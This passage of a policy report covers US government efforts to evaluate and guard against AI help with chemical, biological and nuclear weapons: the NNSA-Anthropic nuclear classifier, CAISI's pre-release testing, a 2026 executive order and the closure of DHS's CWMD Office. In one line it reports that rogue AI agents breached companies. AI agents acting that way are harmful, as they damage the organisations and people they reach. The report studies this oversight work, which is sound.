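The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) explains why uplift is difficult to measure. It summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts from government, industry and academia. Biological data are uneven, results vary with the setting, and much laboratory knowledge is unwritten practical skill. People also combine several models and tools, which a test of a single model may not capture. Testing is also slow, and one participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from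 2022. The experts warned against assuming that impressive answers translate into real capability or that today's practical obstacles will last.

NNSA's best-known contribution is its work on a safeguard, a classifier that uses AI to sort nuclear-related conversations into concerning and benign ones. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it had worked on the classifier with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025) reports 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. Anthropic was also developing a way to block the concerning conversations while allowing legitimate questions about nuclear engineering.

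The accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, dangerous conversations that the classifier misses and harmless ones that it flags, so it does not show on its own how much dangerous material would get through. It also does not measure what the model knows. But the project did overcome one difficulty with classified work. Anthropic said that nuclear information is so sensitive that a private company would struggle to evaluate the risks alone. With NNSA's help, the company could build a working classifier without publishing the knowledge behind it. The classifier is also a clear example of the guardrails Biden had asked the Energy Department for, although it arrived seven months after Trump cancelled the order.

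In chemistry, the closest match to Callahan's plan did not appear until October 2026, two and a half years after DHS finished its report. *DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) introduces a benchmark by the company Scale AI that tests whether language models help when the same chemical answer could serve legitimate research or an attack. The benchmark came out of a research agreement that Scale signed with NIST's testing centre in February 2025. Government experts advised on its scope and question categories, and it gives developers some of that expertise in a form they can use without clearances.

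### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) still kept much of the institute's work on testing for dangerous capabilities. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick also told it to work with DHS and the Energy Department on evaluation methods, and expanded its work on foreign AI systems.

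By late 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the one from 2025, and still includes biosecurity and chemical weapons.

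On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated the older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the testing works:

- CAISI evaluates models before release, and can continue to assess them afterwards.
- Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so evaluators can see what a model is able to do as well as what it normally refuses to do.
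- Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security.
- The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that companies had not released. NIST's announcement does not list the models or give any scores, and it refers to national security risks without naming biology or chemistry. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which matches CAISI's standing mission. It adds that the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or any controls it might impose after a bad result. The public cannot tell how many of the evaluations included biological or chemical testing.

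The centre had also recently changed directors. Chris Fall replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### The 2026 turn towards cyber capabilities

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service, a classified benchmarking process will determine which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency leads that work. NIST has only a supporting role in arranging for companies to disclose their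 models.

This differs considerably from Biden's 2023 order, which listed CBRN weapons first among the dangers that defined a dual-use model. Under the new criterion, a specialised biological model with no hacking ability would presumably fall outside the review. The change may matter less in practice for the leading chatbots, because a model that is very good at hacking will often be good at science too, and CAISI can still test it for biological risks under its own agreements. But those agreements are with particular companies, and developers of biological design tools are not required to sign one.

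The emphasis on hacking is understandable. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, only weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The administration has also gone beyond voluntary measures, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes an administration still struggling to settle on a clear policy for overseeing the technology.

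### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Officials had not released the White House's voluntary AI testing framework, its metrics or its start date as of 4 August, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

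In June 2026, The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and adds that the instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on 30 June to ask that CAISI resume publication (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The pause does not seem to have been complete or permanent, since NIST's site lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June. But anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, so outsiders depend less on CAISI's report about it than they would on a report about an unreleased American model.

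There are good reasons to keep parts of this work secret. A detailed set of weapons questions with correct answers would help an attacker. Developers could also train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and their models would then score well without being any safer. The law restricts some nuclear information. If evaluators announced a weakness before the company fixed it, they would help anyone who wanted to exploit it.

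Outsiders still have little information about these tests. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about them. It also warns that the new voluntary review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argued that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI results on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

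The reasons for secrecy apply to test questions, answers and unfixed weaknesses. They are much less convincing for the list of subjects tested, the number of evaluations, or whether a developer fixed a problem before release. The experts at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 meeting suggested making general findings public and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. Outsiders still could not repeat a classified test, but they could see whether the government had looked for biological risks. Independent experts with security clearances could check what was withheld.

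Complete secrecy can also create a security problem. A government testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to explore how someone might make one, and other countries may suspect that it wants the weapon. Biden's memorandum told the Energy Department, DHS and the AI Safety Institute to plan safeguards so that nobody would mistake classified evaluations for the development of offensive capabilities. Publishing the purpose and limits of the tests would be one way to reduce that suspicion.

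## The advisory board and the office inside DHS

NIST and the Energy Department could test AI models, but neither was responsible for carrying out the DHS report. DHS had two bodies of its own that might have done so. One was a new advisory board that included the heads of several leading AI companies. The other was the CWMD Office, which had written the report and was then trying to avoid being shut down.

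### A board for critical infrastructure

DHS announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board on 26 April 2024, three days before it announced that the report had gone to the President. Biden had asked for the Board in Executive Order 14110. DHS's official notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), also cites the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which lets the secretary set up advisory committees without an order from the President.

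The Board was set up to advise the secretary on AI in critical infrastructure, the systems the country depends on, such as energy and transport. Mayorkas, who chaired it without a vote, told reporters that its advice would cover all 16 sectors the government treats as critical, according to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*. The Board could only give the secretary information, advice and recommendations. Because the subject was sensitive, DHS exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires such committees to meet in public.

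The notice allowed up to 35 members, and DHS began with 22. Barr reported that they came from software and hardware companies, infrastructure operators, government, civil rights groups and universities. Morris (2024) names four technology chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Other members included Ed Bastian of Delta Air Lines and Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland. *DHS Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (Thropp, 2024) also lists Kathy Warden of the defence company Northrop Grumman and Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP.

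### What the CWMD Office wanted from the Board

The CWMD Office recommended using the Board to share information, establish best practices and reduce the risks of AI in CBRN-related work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024).

There was a good case for this. Callahan had found that AI developers were each handling CBRN risks in their own way, and the Board would let several of their chief executives meet privately with Prabhakar, whose office was about to release the DNA screening framework. The subject was also at least partly within the Board's remit, because chemicals, nuclear reactors and health care are among the 16 sectors, and DHS had left the scope of the Board's activities open.

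The Board was mainly supposed to help infrastructure operators use AI safely, whereas the CWMD Office was worried about people who might use AI to make a weapon, and who may have no connection to those operators. DHS did not list biosecurity or chemical weapons experts among the groups it had drawn the Board's members from. The Board advised a secretary who had no general power to regulate AI models, so any best practices it agreed on would have been voluntary.

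The Board might still have complemented the AI Safety Institute's technical guidance. A chief executive is unlikely to write a test of whether an AI model gives dangerous answers about chemistry, but can decide whether the company pays for one.

Some experts objected that the Board's members had conflicts of interest, according to Medial's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board*, a short news summary. The Board's structure gives this objection some support, because DHS appointed every member as a "representative" of an organisation or interest and ruled out special government employees, the category of outside adviser to whom federal conflict-of-interest law applies. The department did promise a balanced membership in its notice, and the civil rights and academic members provided some balance.

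The conflict of interest would have been greater for CBRN than for infrastructure. An AI company advising an electricity grid on safe use is partly advising its own customer, but one that helps decide which answers about toxins are unacceptable is helping set the standard for its own product. The CWMD Office could hardly avoid this conflict, since the companies knew their models best and its whole approach relied on their cooperation. That was a reason to include independent specialists as well.

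John Cohen, a former head of intelligence at DHS, told Barr that the Board was a good step but that the government was still using strategies designed for "the threats of yesterday".

### The Board's framework and its end

In November 2024, DHS published a voluntary framework, developed with the Board, that divided responsibility for safe AI in critical infrastructure among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Biden had created the Board to do this work. The framework was poorly suited to the CWMD Office's more specialised proposals, such as keeping data on toxicity out of public databases.

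The Board had little time to do anything else. On 20 January 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's order, which was one of the Board's two legal foundations. The other remained, so the rescission alone did not abolish the Board. But that same week the acting secretary of DHS ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees, which would have left the Board empty even if it still legally existed. Under the notice, the secretary could extend the Board every two years. Without an extension, its first term would have run out in April 2026.

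Congress remains somewhat interested in the Board's subject. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, the explanation accompanying the department's spending law, directs DHS's cybersecurity agency to brief lawmakers on AI emergency planning across critical infrastructure. The agency therefore has some responsibility for the infrastructure work, whether or not there is a board.

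### An office with an expiry date

The CWMD Office was the more natural body to carry out the report. DHS formed it in December 2017 under James McDonnell, who ran the department's nuclear detection office (Crews, 2017, *DHS Forms Office to Coordinate Efforts Against Weapons of Mass Destruction*). A year later Congress wrote the office into law, but only for five years, through the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2018.

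The office's early years were difficult. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration has gutted programs aimed at detecting weapons of mass destruction* (2019) reported that the department had cancelled dozens of training exercises and that scores of scientists and policy experts had left. More than 30 current and former employees and contractors told the paper that the changes had put Americans at greater risk. In July 2022, GAO described frequent leadership changes, faltering morale and high staff turnover. Callahan, who took over in August 2023, acknowledged these problems in testimony to a House subcommittee and said that morale and feedback from partners had since begun to improve (Callahan 2024, *Securing our Nation from WMDs*).

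The five years were due to end on 21 December 2023, less than two months after Biden gave DHS the AI assignment. Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office’s salvation* (2023) reported that hundreds of people stood to lose their jobs and that Callahan told lawmakers about an "emotionally fraught" staff meeting. The House passed an extension, but Senator Rand Paul's procedural objections stalled it in the Senate, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. The office stayed open under a temporary reprieve.

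The uncertainty hurt the office, which lost 24 federal employees, about a tenth of its federal workforce, between October 2023 and February 2024. Half of them left in December. Callahan put the loss at more than 300 person-years of experience. The departures spanned most of the time the office spent preparing the AI report.

The threat may have influenced the report as well. Callahan told Washington AI Network that the office had shown its value by bringing together developers, other agencies and foreign allies. She was probably right, but an office that needs support from Congress, the rest of government and industry has a reason to prefer recommendations that most of them can accept. There is no direct evidence that this shaped the report, and Callahan had other reasons for favouring voluntary standards, including her experience in online advertising.

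The office had reached its main conclusions by 20 March 2024, five weeks before it finished the report. In her testimony that day, Callahan warned that AI would probably make CBRN attacks easier, and she favoured voluntary commitments.

AI was also a small part of what the office did. Biden's 2025 budget requested $418 million and 259 federal staff for it. Its largest responsibilities included BioWatch, which samples the air for signs of a biological attack in more than 30 metropolitan areas, and Securing the Cities, its radiation detection programme for local police. The office already used AI in cargo screening and biosurveillance, but working with AI developers on what their models should refuse to answer was a much newer task.

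### The implementation plan

In July 2024, Callahan told Washington AI Network that the office was "working on an implementation plan" for the report. She gave no date for the plan and did not say whether the office would publish it. The office had about six months before Biden left the White House. Most of the recommendations depended on other agencies, developers or database owners, so the office could not carry out much of the plan alone.

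Callahan mentioned the AI work again after she left DHS in 2025, in an opinion article in The Hill opposing the office's closure, *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. She wrote that the office had studied how AI could "eventually" make weapons easier to develop, but did not mention a plan or any recommendation that DHS had carried out. This is only weak evidence that DHS never acted on the plan, because she was writing mainly about stadium security and local police, and an internal plan might never have become public. The office that was supposed to carry out the plan no longer exists.

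### How DHS dismantled the office

The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks and criticises the administration, reports in *Agency Breakdown Department of Homeland Security DHS* (2026) that an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, began targeting the office's biological detection programme in February 2025. Talking Points Memo reported that DOGE was close to shutting the whole office, which then had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors.

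In her article, Callahan argued that closing the office would save little, since it accounted for less than 1% of the DHS budget, and would break up networks that had taken years to build. Local officials in Seattle told her that the BioWatch committees were the only place where public health and public safety leaders met regularly. American cities were also about to host the 2026 World Cup.

The administration could not abolish the office on its own, because a long-standing rule in DHS's annual spending laws stops the department from using its money to reorganise itself without permission from Congress. For the 2026 budget, the administration asked for an exception that would let it dismantle the office completely and move its work elsewhere. Congress agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). The exception became section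 513 of Public Law 119-86. Representative Andy Ogles had introduced a bill in February 2026 to keep the office authorised for another year, but congress.wiki's *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (2026) records no progress after its introduction.

By May 2026 DHS had closed the office and dispersed its functions, funding and staff, according to *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026), a post on a specialist blog about chemical security. Many employees seem to have left before then. The office had 223 federal employees in September 2024, 200 a year later and 137 at the end of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026).

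The same analysis shows where some of the work went:

| Work | New home | Funding for fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological support | Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | $83.7 million |
| Securing the Cities | FEMA | $34.5 million |
| Training, exercises and readiness | FEMA | $19.6 million |
| CBRN risk and detection planning, and the National Biosurveillance Integration Center | Office of the Secretary | $57 million |

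These programmes add up to about $195 million, compared with the $409 million that the office received in 2025. Not all of the difference is a cut, because other work moved too, such as the radiation detectors at ports of entry, which Customs and Border Protection took over. But the administration's budget request for 2027 includes no money for the three FEMA programmes in the account that now pays for them. In its document, the Senate committee also invites FEMA to recommend "efficiencies or reductions", so some of them may not last long at FEMA.

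Coyle thinks parts of the reorganisation make sense, since border officers already use the radiation detectors and FEMA already runs much of the department's training. But Coyle thinks the greater loss is influence, because a civil service coordinator has replaced the assistant secretary. That loss affects the AI report more than the detectors, which a police department can use whoever supplies them, because much of the report depended on somebody senior persuading other agencies and AI companies to act. The risk planning team in the secretary's office is the most plausible home for what remains of that work, since the CWMD Office had promised to build AI into its threat assessments.

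Congress has stopped funding the office and allowed DHS to dismantle it, but Coyle pointed out in May that Congress had not rewritten the 2018 law, which still describes an office led by an assistant secretary. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) was still managing money under the office's name on 30 August, but these were two-year funds from the 2025 budget, so they are not evidence that the office survived.

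### Biological detection after the office

DHS's Science and Technology Directorate has continued one part of the report's agenda, using AI to spot biological threats. In September 2026 it launched a prize competition for AI methods that help identify such threats. Its leaders described biosurveillance as one of their top three priorities, according to *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026). They want to add test sites, possibly in Austin, Miami and Seattle, to those in New York, where boxes in the subway hold about 16 detection technologies under evaluation.

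This work could help protect people in an attack whether or not the attacker used AI. But a detector in a subway station can only raise the alarm after somebody has released an agent, while the CWMD Office's proposals on data and chatbots were meant to stop people before they could release one.

The directorate may also struggle to pay for its plans. Julie Brewer, one of its leaders, promised "large investments", but the administration requested $754 million for the directorate in 2027, about 9% less than Congress provided for 2026. Its staff fell from 537 to 402 between September 2024 and March 2026.
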